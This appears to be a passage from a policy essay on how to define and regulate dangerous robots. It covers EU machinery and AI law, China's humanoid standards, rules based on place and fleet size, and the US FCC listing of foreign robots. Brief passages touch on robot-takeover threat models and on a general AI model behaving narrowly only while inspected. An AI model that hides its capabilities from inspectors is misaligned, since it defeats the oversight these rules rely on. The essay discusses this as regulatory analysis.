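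A court could infer that a group of robots shared an objective from evidence such as command logs, shared instructions, and machines arriving at the same place within seconds of each other. But most of this evidence appears after the robots have started to act, so a shared objective is more useful for deciding who is guilty, or for increasing a sentence, than for deciding which fleets need approval in advance. Common control is a better proxy for approval decisions because officials can check it beforehand.

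### Adding up dangerous quantities

EU law on dangerous chemicals has a well-developed method for counting things that are harmless in small amounts. The Seveso III Directive applies to sites that hold at least a set quantity of a dangerous substance. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine has to notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, it also needs a detailed safety report and emergency plans.

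The law counts everything at a location under one operator's control, so dividing the chlorine among several tanks doesn't help. It also adds different substances with similar hazards. The site is covered if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

where each q is the quantity of a substance on the site and each Q is that substance's threshold. Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, which has a lower threshold of 50 tonnes. The sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the law applies even though neither substance reaches its own limit.

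The same formula could cover mixed fleets. A company with 60 delivery drones and 15 surveying drones would be below the proposed permit limits of 100 and 25. But 60/100 + 15/25 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the company would need a certificate under a Seveso-style rule. The thresholds could also be lower for more dangerous machines, so that one heavy crop sprayer counts as much as ten small delivery drones.

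The analogy is weaker on distance. The directive counts by site because chemicals have to be fairly close together to burn or leak in the same accident, but drones can gather from further away. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 45 km in half an hour, so a rule about coordinated attacks might count all the drones an operator keeps within that distance of a city. A shared software fault can affect robots at the same moment however far apart they are.

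The directive also covers neighbouring sites with different owners. Authorities must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could set off an accident at another, and the operators must share information. This rule comes closer to fitting the 10,000 household robots, because their owners are connected only by a common danger.

Aviation law treats every aircraft of the same design as a group. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the same flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Nearly 400 aircraft stopped flying, even though they belonged to dozens of airlines.

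A regulator could treat household robots in the same way and hold the manufacturer responsible for the whole group. For example, once 1,000 robots accepted updates from the same source, the manufacturer might have to register the number, release updates in stages, and report dangerous faults. The owners wouldn't have to do anything, which is sensible because none of them controls more than one robot.

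## Rules on use and place instead of on the machine

Every test so far depends on a feature of a robot or a group of robots. A rival view is that the law should depend on what a robot does and where. For example, the danger posed by NBAA's inspection drones depends on where they fly. EU law already relies heavily on a machine's intended use, China is drafting standards for different uses, and RAND's researchers propose restrictions that tighten near sensitive sites.

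### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets no general limit on a machine's weight, speed or connectivity. It starts from hazards. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to

1. define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that is easy to predict;
2. identify the hazards it could create in those conditions;
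3. estimate each risk from the likelihood and severity of an injury;
4. remove the hazard by design if possible, then add guards or other protection, and finally warn users about whatever danger remains.

Most of the detailed requirements apply only if the machine has the corresponding hazard. For example, the rules on travelling machines apply to the humanoid but not to the fixed arms in the unstaffed factory.

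For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself. An outside body must assess six categories, two of which involve machine learning: safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", and similar safety systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system. Suppose a learned model in the humanoid detects people and stops the arm before it hits them. If the model counts as self-evolving, an outside body must examine it, but not the software that folds laundry. Under the current wording, it is debatable whether a model that learns only before sale counts as self-evolving.

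The rules for autonomous mobile machines come closest to a rule about place. Depending on the risks, such a machine must work in an enclosed and protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. Where relevant, it must also let a supervisor monitor it remotely and stop it, restart it or move it somewhere safe. If this function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. The offline humanoid has no radio, so it could break the supervision rule wherever it worked. Its maker would have to argue that remote supervision wasn't relevant, perhaps because someone is always in the room.

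The Regulation excludes aircraft, road vehicles, and household appliances that come under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so it does not cover the drone fleet or the vacuum. It may not cover the 10,000 household robots either, if general-purpose robots count as appliances. A humanoid sold to do laundry at home could then come under a different safety law from an identical one sold to a hotel.

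"Use" in this law mostly means the use that the manufacturer expects at the time of sale. An owner who fits a stronger motor may need a new assessment, because some unplanned changes that affect safety count as a "substantial modification". Moving a humanoid from a warehouse to a nursery doesn't count on its own, because it doesn't change the machine physically or digitally. The Regulation lets national governments make their own rules to protect people while a machine is in use, and the move to the nursery would be a matter for those rules.

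Even this law lists some machines by type. Certain circular saws and portable chainsaws must go through special assessment procedures, and the European Commission can add new categories based on factors such as how many people a machine could harm. If a category poses a serious potential risk, the Commission must require outside assessment when, for instance, methods for assessing the new technology are uncertain or there are no harmonised standards. These are officially listed standards that give manufacturers who follow them a presumption of compliance. Humanoids look like a plausible candidate. The law firm CMS noted in *Physical AI* that even the new standards for ordinary industrial robots weren't yet harmonised by June 2026.

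### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act also classifies AI as high-risk based on its function. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), another law firm's overview, explains that a robot isn't high-risk merely because it is a robot. AI is high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if it has a listed use, such as selecting job applicants, whether or not a robot is involved.

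*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't qualify, but AI does qualify if its failure would endanger someone. A program that moves the humanoid's arms would therefore qualify, because a mistake could injure someone, while a program that chooses the order in which it washes plates would not. If one learned model does both jobs, the whole model probably qualifies.

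Originally, high-risk AI in a machine would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety law, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that this excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI.

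The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, machine safety systems based on machine learning must meet the Regulation's own rules, which begin to apply on 20 January 2027.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendment, says the protection was moved rather than dropped. This is mostly right for manufacturers, since the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. But the amendment doesn't require the Commission to carry over the Act's separate duties for businesses that use high-risk AI, such as assigning trained people to oversee it. Those duties matter a great deal for rules on use and place, because the business that uses a robot decides where it works.

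Household robots may be regulated even less strictly. Under the amendment, a product isn't high-risk by the product-safety route if it needs an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. If the 10,000 household robots count as domestic appliances and need an outside check only for their Wi-Fi, they would be outside the Machinery Regulation and probably not high-risk by this route either. The Cyber Resilience Act's security duties would still apply.

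Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped in confusing ways, and the amendment removes much of the overlap. The Machinery Regulation requires certain safety records to be available for a year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. A company that keeps them for a year satisfies both, so this was a weak example of the contradictions Perlo and colleagues described.

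### China's standard system

China has started with technical standards. On 28 February 2026, a committee of its industry ministry released a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. Henan Provincial Government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and industry users helped develop it. *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists the system's six parts: common foundations, "brain-inspired" computing, limbs and components, complete systems, applications, and safety and ethics.

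The framework's part on applications comes closest to rules on use, because it covers how companies develop, operate and maintain humanoids in different settings. According to Freshfields, the framework wasn't public in July 2026, so outsiders couldn't check whether it banned humanoids from any setting.

The system is a plan for writing standards and isn't binding by itself. Liu classes it as a standardisation framework, in contrast to the EU's binding laws. The committee also published a first list of 52 standards. SESEC reports the status of 14 related projects, none of which was finished. Most were being drafted or were open for comment, and one to grade the intelligence of embodied AI had been cancelled. The nine with national project numbers carry the letter Z, which marks guidance documents in China. But Chinese law makes some national standards mandatory, so a later one could bind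 manufacturers.

Some local measures may have practical effects sooner. Freshfields reports that Hangzhou is developing a tiered classification of embodied AI products. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that can give each humanoid a unique identity from manufacture to recycling. This could help officials trace a robot they find where it isn't allowed, but it wouldn't prevent the robot from entering.

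### Capability against context

Vermeer and colleagues would base restrictions on both a robot's capabilities and its surroundings. They would usually allow a robot vacuum in homes and offices with very few rules. It might need more regulation on a military base or in close contact with vulnerable people. They would ban it from a military command centre and the Oval Office, because the risk of spying or sabotage there far outweighs the little work it saves.

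The same robot vacuum can overhear or damage different things depending on where it is used. The main advantage of a rule on place is that it can reflect these differences. A limit on sensors strict enough to protect a command centre would make most robot vacuums illegal at home, where the worst harm they can do is much less serious.

The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose a humanoid drops what it is carrying once in every 1,000 hours of work. In a warehouse aisle where someone is within reach 1% of the time, a dropped load would endanger a person about once in 100,000 hours. In a care home where someone is within reach 80% of the time, this would happen about once in 1,250 hours. The robot is equally reliable in both places, but the risk to people is 80 times higher in the care home, even before accounting for the residents' frailty.

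A rule on place still misses something in each of the five test cases.

| Test case | Lower-risk place | Higher-risk place | What a rule on place can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum | An ordinary home | A command centre | It can still spy on the home |
| Offline humanoid | A warehouse with trained staff | A care home or fuel depot | It can walk from one to another |
| Unstaffed factory | An industrial estate | A site beside a fuel depot | Its products leave the site |
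| Drone fleet | Farmland | A stadium or refinery | It can cross a boundary in seconds |
| Identical household robots | An ordinary home | A defence minister's home | One fault can affect 10,000 permitted homes |

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keep-out zones around especially vulnerable sites and groups of people. They don't say how large the zones should be, and the right size depends on the robot. If a zone extends 1 km from a fuel depot, a humanoid walking at 5 km/h takes 12 minutes to cross it, which gives guards time to react, but a delivery drone flying at 90 km/h takes 40 seconds.

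### Keeping a robot where it belongs

A rule on place works only if the robot stays where it is allowed to be. Suppose the offline humanoid works legally in a warehouse 2 km from the fuel depot. A mistaken instruction, a fault or an order from a malicious owner could send it to the depot, a 24-minute walk away. It would arrive with the same strength and skill it had in the warehouse. Without a radio, it couldn't receive a keep-away signal or send an alert that it had left.

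One reply is that geofencing can keep robots in or out of an area. A geofence is a software boundary, usually a stored map that the robot compares with its position. This should prevent many honest mistakes, and it can work offline if the robot can determine its position. But the humanoid can't receive GPS, so it would have to rely on its cameras and its own record of its movements. Errors in that record can build up over a long walk. GPS itself works poorly indoors and can't reliably distinguish a command centre from the office next door. The map also becomes outdated. If officials create a keep-out zone today, the offline humanoid's map won't include it until a technician's next visit.

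A geofence also depends on whoever controls the software. The drone maker DJI built no-fly zones into its products for more than a decade. In January 2025 it replaced most of them in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, although the legal restrictions on flying in those areas hadn't changed. An owner who wants to send a robot somewhere forbidden may also be able to remove the geofence.

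Physical barriers are more dependable because they work regardless of what software the robot runs. A command centre already has locked doors and guards, so banning robots from it takes little extra effort. Ordinary doors and fences are less useful, since humanoids can open doors and drones can fly over fences.

Guarding every school, hospital ward and petrol station would also be impractical. A keep-out rule there would mainly give police and courts grounds to stop a robot and punish its owner. That should deter a delivery company with a business to lose, but it would do little against a hijacker abroad. Place rules therefore offer the best protection at sites that already control entry, such as military bases and refineries.

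### Gaps in present law

Perlo and colleagues find a related gap in certification. Cars usually stay on roads, so an examiner knows roughly where they have to be safe. More mobile robots may enter homes, shops and schools, and no established process exists for certifying them across all of these settings. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to evaluate such robots. Embodied AI also has few reliable benchmarks, and no law requires companies to use them across all the main kinds of risk.

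The rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague too. The Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine "at all times". Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting its actions as it works, sending it an update or something else, and who is supposed to do it. Whether the offline humanoid is legal in the EU could depend on the answer, since a technician who visits once a month can't correct it at all times.

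Under one proposal, governments would require safety certification before a robot goes into public use. Each robot would have a "model card" describing how its developer trained it, how it performed in safety tests, and where it is designed to operate. A government could then make it illegal to use the robot anywhere else, perhaps using remote identification like that required for drones. The tests would vary with the risk, so a toy would be tested differently from a self-driving limousine.

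This would cover the nursery case, because moving a warehouse robot there could break the law even if nobody had modified it. But manufacturers would presumably propose the list of settings, and a company selling a general-purpose humanoid would have a strong incentive to write something as broad as "indoor spaces". The certifier would therefore need to demand separate evidence for warehouses, kitchens and nurseries. Remote identification also wouldn't work for a robot without a transmitter.

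Liu is more concerned that governments don't know where robots are working or what effect they have. Liu compares European, Chinese, American and international rules and concludes that, even together, they don't provide regular information on deployment. Robots may take over some of a worker's tasks long before the job disappears from employment statistics. Liu describes the resulting "governance lag" as three delays: officials notice the change late, institutions respond late, and support reaches workers late.

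Liu proposes four remedies:

- Large users and suppliers would regularly report the robot's model version, its provider, where it works, its tasks and hours, and the effects on staff.
- Each company in the supply chain would be responsible for the decisions it controls, from the AI model to the final installation.
- Changes above a set threshold would trigger an official response, such as advance notice to workers or help with retraining.
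- Funds for affected workers would pay out automatically.

In Liu's warehouse example, a review might start if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu says these numbers are illustrative and nobody has validated them.

A safety regulator could use the same reports, because a rule on place is hard to enforce without knowing which sites have robots. A register of sites and model versions could show which humanoids work within walking distance of a fuel depot, or which hospitals use a model with a newly discovered fault. But the register would show only where the offline humanoid was supposed to work, so someone at the warehouse would have to notice and report that it had left.

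## Combining and enforcing the tests

Each test for dangerous robots misses some machines that another test would cover, so a law will probably need several. How the law combines them can matter more than where it sets each threshold. The tests also have to work when a machine's owner doesn't want officials to examine it closely.

### Four ways to join tests

An "all" rule restricts only machines that meet every test. The US listing of foreign-made robots works this way. A robot that is mobile, heavy and full of sensors stays off the list if it has no network component, or if a US factory built it mostly from American parts.

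Under an "any" rule, meeting one test is enough. The FCC proposed such a rule for drones in the summer of 2026. The FCC's *Seeking Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing* (2026) asked whether to stop further imports and sales of foreign-made drones that the agency had already approved, if they count as "military-grade". Equipment would count if it fits any one of seven descriptions:

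- a drone that weighs 55 pounds or more at take-off;
- a drone that can spray pesticides;
- a drone with a thermal camera;
- a drone with lidar, which measures distances with a laser;
- a docking station where drones land, recharge and transfer data;
- a drone specially designed to incorporate a defence article;
- a drone or ground station built for swarms, including light shows.

According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Extends Trusted-Drone Exemptions, Opens Path to Broader Import Bans*, the drone proposal was the first in which the responsible FCC bureau based restrictions on what a machine can do instead of who made it or where. American-made drones are still exempt. The proposal therefore places an "any" rule inside an "all" rule, because any one of the listed capabilities is enough to restrict a drone, but only if the drone is also foreign-made. The House provision on humanoids has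 the same structure. It bans a robot that meets the whole definition and has at least one link to a foreign adversary.

The seven descriptions show the usual drawback of an "any" rule, which is that it also covers ordinary equipment. The FCC's reasons concern what an army could do with each feature, such as finding people in the dark or mapping structures hidden under trees. Those reasons are true, but they also apply to a great deal of civilian equipment. Surveyors use lidar to map quarries, and fire departments use thermal cameras to find missing people. The agency did ask whether its list included anything that wasn't really military-grade.

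A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two rules can be. Suppose a country has 1,000 dangerous robots and a million harmless ones. It uses four tests, and each one identifies 90% of the dangerous robots but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

- An "all" rule catches 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the dangerous robots and misses 344 of them. It wrongly restricts 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the harmless ones, which is 1,600 robots.
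- An "any" rule catches practically all the dangerous robots. It also restricts 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the harmless ones, which is about 590,000 robots.

Large robots tend to be both heavy and strong, so tests of weight and strength would often single out the same machines. This overlap would make an "all" rule, which restricts only robots that meet every test, closer in effect to an "any" rule, which restricts robots that meet at least one. But adding tests still lets more dangerous machines through under an "all" rule and restricts more harmless ones under an "any" rule.

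A points system is a compromise in which each feature adds to a machine's score and the restriction applies above a set total. The Seveso formula for dangerous chemicals is a kind of points system, because it adds up the quantity of each chemical as a fraction of its threshold.

The remaining option is for each test to trigger its own duty. A strong robot has to pass contact tests, a connected one has to receive security updates, and a large fleet has to introduce new software in stages. Most of the example policies in RAND's report on robot catastrophes take this form. Vermeer and colleagues suggest separate rules for speed and torque, for wireless reception and for software updates, and leave regulators to choose among them for each setting.

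### The five cases under each rule

The table below applies four simple tests to the five cases. The thresholds are invented for illustration and don't come from any law.

- Physical power means that the machine could seriously injure an adult.
- Connection means a data link while it is working, including a link inside a factory.
- Manufacturing means that it makes robots or parts for them.
- Number means at least 100 machines under common control.

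The table assumes that the household robots are humanoids that get their updates over the internet, and that the factory has fewer than 100 arms on an internal network.

| Test case | Physical power | Connection | Manufacturing | Number | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum | No | Yes | No | No | Free | Restricted |
| Offline humanoid | Yes | No | No | No | Free | Restricted |
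| Unstaffed factory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Free | Restricted |
| Drone fleet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Free | Restricted |
| Identical household robots | Yes | Yes | No | No | Free | Restricted |

The "all" rule restricts nothing and the "any" rule restricts everything, so neither separates the cases at all.

Whether a result is a mistake depends on the restriction. If the owner needs a licence before switching the machine on, the "any" rule wrongly restricts the vacuum and the factory. The vacuum needs better security but hardly a licensed owner, and the factory is ordinary automation as long as it doesn't expand itself. The "all" rule wrongly exempts the drone fleet, the household robots and arguably the offline humanoid.

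The American listing has prompted a similar argument about false alarms. *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners* (Schenck, 2026) complains that "advanced" turned out to be a very low bar. The listing uses an "all" rule, but such a rule can still be broad if each of its tests is easy to meet.

Dropping the manufacturing test improves the "all" rule a little, because the drone fleet then meets all three remaining tests and needs a licence. But suppose the owner removes the radios, loads the day's routes by cable each morning, and lets the drones navigate with their own cameras. The fleet still has 150 drones, each carrying 7,800 joules, but it no longer meets the connection test, so it no longer needs a licence. The owner has avoided the rule by making the fleet more dangerous in at least one respect, since nobody can now recall the drones in an emergency.

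This can happen with any "all" rule that includes connection. A manufacturer will look for the test that is cheapest to fail, and removing a radio costs less than making a robot weak. An "all" rule is safer when failing any one test removes most of the danger. RAND's worst-case combination of mobility, dexterity and on-board computing comes closer to meeting that condition, at least for a robot insurgency, because a robot without hands or legs would be much less useful in one.

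A points system avoids the sudden escape, but somebody has to choose the weights. If each test in the table is worth one point, the offline humanoid scores the same as the vacuum, which can't be right. If physical power is worth two points, the vacuum scores 1, the humanoid 2, the household robots 3, and the factory and the drones 4 each. A threshold of 2 then restricts everything except the vacuum, while a threshold of 3 also exempts the humanoid. The weights mostly reflect how much the person who chose them worries about each danger, even though they look scientific. The factory and the drone fleet also get the same score for different reasons, so a regulator couldn't tell from the score whether to ask for a fence or a fleet certificate.

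Separate duties work best for the five cases. Only security duties apply to the vacuum. The offline humanoid must pass force tests, and removing its radio exempts it only from radio-related duties. The drone operator has duties for strength, connection and number, and removing the radios would end only the connection duties.

Testing each trait separately can miss dangers that exist only in combination. Strength, connection and number might each be acceptable alone, but 10,000 strong robots on one update server warrant more than the ordinary requirements for each trait. RAND would add a few narrow rules that apply only when all of their conditions are met, such as its proposed civilian ban on robots that are armed, generally capable and run AGI. That seems right, because a ban needs a more accurate test than a duty to register does.

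### What an inspector can see

A customs officer can weigh a robot without switching it on, and a photograph is enough to check for hands, legs and wheels. Measuring force and speed requires a working robot and instruments, and the results are reliable only until somebody changes the software.

Checking for a radio is practical when approving a new model but is a poor way to catch cheating in the field. During approval, an engineer can open the case and study the design documents to determine whether the robot has a radio. A field inspector could easily miss one, because it can share a chip smaller than a fingernail with functions that the robot needs. A scanner can detect a radio that is transmitting, but one that only receives emits almost nothing. The owner can also plug in a cheap adapter after the inspector leaves.

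Software is even harder to inspect. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could prohibit AGI in the systems that control mobile robots and allow only narrow AI, specialised for navigation and particular tasks. They would let an AGI model generate the narrow one, as long as a human authorised and supervised the process. An inspector would then have to distinguish a narrow model written by a general one from a general model that behaved narrowly during the inspection, and nobody has a dependable test for this.

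A factory is difficult to hide, though what it makes may not be obvious from outside. In the comments under his 2023 Understanding AI essay on control of the physical world, Timothy B. Lee wrote that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, that local officials will want to meet the chief executive, and that workers will notice if they are building killer robots. Small secret workshops might escape attention, but Lee doubted that they could produce the heavy equipment needed to win a war. His argument depends on the factory having workers, because otherwise only the permit office and the suppliers could notice what it was making.

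An inspector can't tell from one robot how many others share its controller. That information is in sales records, registrations and update server logs, and an owner can obscure the total by splitting a fleet between companies. A shared objective is even harder to establish, because investigators have to infer it from instructions and behaviour.

| Feature | What an inspector can check | How an owner could hide it |
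| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, hands and legs | The robot itself, even switched off | Add parts after the inspection |
| Force and speed | A working robot, with instruments | Restore the full limits in software |
| Connection | The opened case and design documents | Plug in an adapter later |
| Manufacturing | The site, its permits and its orders | Spread the work over small workshops |
| Number under common control | Registers and server logs | Split the fleet on paper |
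| Shared objective | Instructions and past behaviour | Keep the instructions secret until the robots act |

### Two readers on operators and dexterity

In comments on Understanding AI, two other readers of Lee's essay argued over which of these features a law should use. Their comments are not research, but they explain the choice between an accurate test and an enforceable one unusually well.

One reader suggested banning humanoids and other robots that can do physical work only humans can now do, partly to protect jobs and partly to keep computers dependent on people for maintenance. A second reader thought a milder rule would be enough: repair robots could be legal if an on-site operator controlled them and nobody could control them over the internet. This reader argued that the business would still be profitable if each operator could run up to ten robots.

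The first reader replied that a rule against a robot apocalypse has to work worldwide, against people with strong economic reasons to break it, so violations must be easy to detect. A wireless internet link isn't easy to detect, but human-level dexterity is easier. The reader admitted that banning dexterity would have a huge economic cost but thought the benefits might be worth it.

The operator rule looks affordable in a warehouse. If an operator costs $30 an hour and runs ten robots, supervision adds $3 to the cost of each robot-hour. The rule works badly in homes, where each robot would need its own operator unless owners counted as operators. It is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can count robots and operators but can't easily tell whether an operator or a remote server is controlling the robots.

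The reply is only partly right about dexterity. Hands are easy to see, but a software update can change what they can do. A ban on all robot hands would be enforceable but would also cover machines that can barely grip an object. Foreign inspectors also couldn't see the hands if the robots worked inside a closed military plant, where a government that wanted to cheat would probably put them.

The demand for worldwide enforcement comes from the particular danger this reader had in mind. Most robot law has a more modest purpose. If France requires humanoids to pass a force test, the test protects people in France even if no other country requires one.

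### Evasion, rogue builders and inspection at scale

Vermeer and colleagues draw on earlier debates about autonomous weapons to explain why bans on robots' capabilities may fail. A ban first requires agreement that it is necessary, which will be hard to get when the robots are useful. It must then be enforced, and enforcement can fail in different ways depending on who is building the robots.

A law-abiding company may design around the definition. If the law bans robots with two hands, the company can sell a robot with one hand and an attachment point for a second. An official can partly prevent this by basing the rule on what the robot can do after a likely modification, much as EU law takes foreseeable misuse into account.

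A rogue builder who makes a dangerous robot in a garage won't submit it for approval, so requiring approval before sale won't stop them. Governments can still punish possession of such a robot and ask sellers of unusual parts to report large orders. RAND's researchers acknowledge that safe design applies mainly to responsible companies and that other measures have to deal with malicious ones.

Even honest companies could build more robots than officials can inspect. Examining a year's output of 33 million wheeled robots for 20 minutes each would take 11 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 6,100 inspectors. Regulators therefore approve a model and trust the factory to keep building robots that match it.

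Random checks can test that trust. They are a good defence against a manufacturer that cheats routinely, but a very weak one against a carefully placed device. Suppose 1% of a shipment of 10,000 robots contain a forbidden radio. An inspector who opens 300 robots at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the radios. If a saboteur has altered only one robot, the chance of finding it falls to 3%.

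### How the United States enforces its listing

The United States enforces its listing when a model enters the market. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them. *Covered List Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that this requirement covers virtually every product that emits radio energy, even unintentionally. The FCC, a telecoms regulator, can therefore block a robot even though it has no general power over robots.

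The applicant has to certify that its product isn't on the Covered List. Sidley points out that for robots this means calculating and certifying the share of American components, whereas previously companies mostly had to check whether a name was on a government list. The manufacturer does the calculation itself, so the system relies heavily on its honesty. A manufacturer that makes a false statement can lose its authorisation.

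A few days before the robot listing, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) proposed checking such statements by having applicants list every component, who made it, where, and what share of the value came from each country. The FCC estimated the cost at up to $10,000 for a device's hardware list and under $5,000 for each existing software program. A total of $15,000 would add $1.50 to the price of each robot in a run of 10,000, but $300 in a run of 50.

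The same document describes a possible loophole in which a manufacturer installs a radio module that already has FCC approval and relies on the module's authorisation instead of seeking one for the finished product. The FCC asked whether manufacturers could use this to get around the listing of foreign-made routers and similar goods, and proposed requiring full certification for every device in a listed category, whoever made it. It also worried that listed companies might keep inventing new brand names to get past inspectors at ports.

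#### Conditional approval

A foreign robot maker that wants to sell a new model can apply for conditional approval only to the Department of War, while makers of drones, routers and inverters can apply to either that department or Homeland Security. Robot makers must apply by 1 January 2028, and Sidley interprets the guidance to mean that they cannot apply after that date.

According to Morgan Lewis, an application must disclose the company's ownership, bill of materials, supply chain, software and plans for manufacturing in the United States. The manufacturing plans must give figures for new jobs, added square feet of factory space, and investment. If the department approves the application, it can check the company's quarterly reports against those promises. It can also end the approval and permanently bar the company from reapplying, and its decisions are final.

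Steptoe reports that the department will assess security risks, the resilience of supply chains and the applicant's commitment to American manufacturing. Only the first has much to do with whether the robot is dangerous. A small Danish company with an excellent security record could fail because it can't afford a factory in Texas, while a larger rival with a weaker record might offset some of its risk by building one. Giving weight to domestic manufacturing makes sense if the aim is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but it's an odd way to decide which robots are safe to have in a home.

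#### Existing models and updates

Existing models can stay on sale only if the FCC authorised them before the listing, so a company can't sell a model that was still unapproved on 28 July 2026, even if it was already in a warehouse. Morrison Foerster adds that any new model or variant needs its own authorisation.

Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred the usual simplified procedure for changing an approved device once it is on the Covered List. Without an exception, Sidley notes, owners of existing robots couldn't have received even a security patch. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) made an exception on the day the robots were listed. Until at least 1 January 2029, it allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security fixes and changes that keep a robot working with new operating systems.

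Someone who bought an approved robot in July 2026 therefore has about two and a half years of guaranteed access to updates, half the minimum support period the EU normally requires. If the FCC let the waiver lapse, the listing would prevent manufacturers from fixing the kind of flaw the government cited to justify the listing. An extension seems likely, since the FCC has already extended the equivalent waiver for drones from 2027 to 2029. Making security fixes permanently lawful would still be better.

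Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* warns that the waiver doesn't cover hardware. If the offline humanoid's maker finds that a knee joint cracks after a year, it may need special permission to sell the same model with a stronger joint. A safety regulator would normally want that change made as soon as possible.

#### Imports for research

Companies may currently import up to 4,000 units of an unapproved model to test it, develop products or find out whether it would sell. The FCC proposes to lower this limit to 40 for equipment on the Covered List and to allow these imports only for testing and product development. Its chief engineer could approve more units in writing. The proposal came six days before robots were added to the list, but it would cover them because it applies to everything on the list.

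Forty robots are enough for a laboratory studying how a Chinese humanoid walks or whether it has a backdoor, but they may be too few for a company that trains its AI on data from several hundred robots working at once. The FCC based the figure on its experience of testing devices, which mostly means measuring radio signals, so it may not know what robotics companies need. However, 4,000 humanoids would be a large share of the world's annual production, and it would be hard to argue that so many were only for testing.

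The FCC also asked whether to abolish the exception that lets an individual import up to three devices for personal use, reasoning that hijacked devices could be networked into a larger threat. That threat depends on the number of devices, but the people covered by the exception own almost none of the robots.

### Changes and court challenges

The FCC first allowed a change to an existing robot's hardware in October 2026. *Covered List Roundup* reports that the agency granted a waiver for modifications to a robot that was on the market before the listing, and predicts more such waivers while permanent rules are pending. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* describes a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots, apparently the same decision. The policy is meant to strengthen American industry, yet Intel, one of the country's main chip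 manufacturers, needed an exception from it.

In the same week, the FCC barred two products because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. New restrictions on components from named companies had taken effect on 13 October. Wiley notes that no central list identifies the companies whose chips are restricted, so manufacturers have to trace their suppliers' ownership themselves.

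*Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the listing mechanism "brutally fast" and difficult to undo in court. The FCC listed the robots a day after it received the agencies' finding, while the FAA's proposed limits on drone fleets had been in the normal process for almost 16 months by early December. The FCC concluded that the law required it to list the robots once it had the finding, which makes it harder for opponents to argue that the agency used its judgment badly.

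Courts have sometimes intervened in how the list works. In 2024, in a case brought by the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as "unjustifiably broad", and the agency had to write a new one. The companies stayed on the list, but the ruling shows that judges will examine the FCC's definitions even when they leave the security finding alone. The definition of an advanced robotic device, which covers machines from humanoids to warehouse carts, might be open to a similar challenge, although the agencies behind the finding wrote that definition and the FCC only adopted it.

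In a broader challenge, DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026), filed on 20 February, asked another federal appeals court to review the December 2025 listing of foreign-made drones and of DJI's own equipment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting*, DJI argues that the FCC broke administrative procedure, went beyond what Congress had authorised and denied the company due process. A ruling for DJI on authority could also weaken the robot listing, which relies on the same statute and the same kind of finding. A ruling on due process might help challengers to the robot listing less, since that listing doesn't name any company.

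### Cost and competitiveness against acting early

The technology industry objects that these restrictions are expanding faster than anyone has assessed their drawbacks. The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026) warns of significant consequences for American supply chains, consumers and innovation. Supporters think the approvals process addresses this concern. In one of the endorsements the FCC published, the Digital Progress Institute describes conditional approval as an incremental way to target the risk without inhibiting innovation.

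Whether it does so depends on how many approvals the Department of War grants and how quickly. A company deciding in 2026 whether to design a robot for the American market can't know either, and has to reveal its suppliers and promise investment before it finds out. That uncertainty hurts even the companies that eventually get approval.

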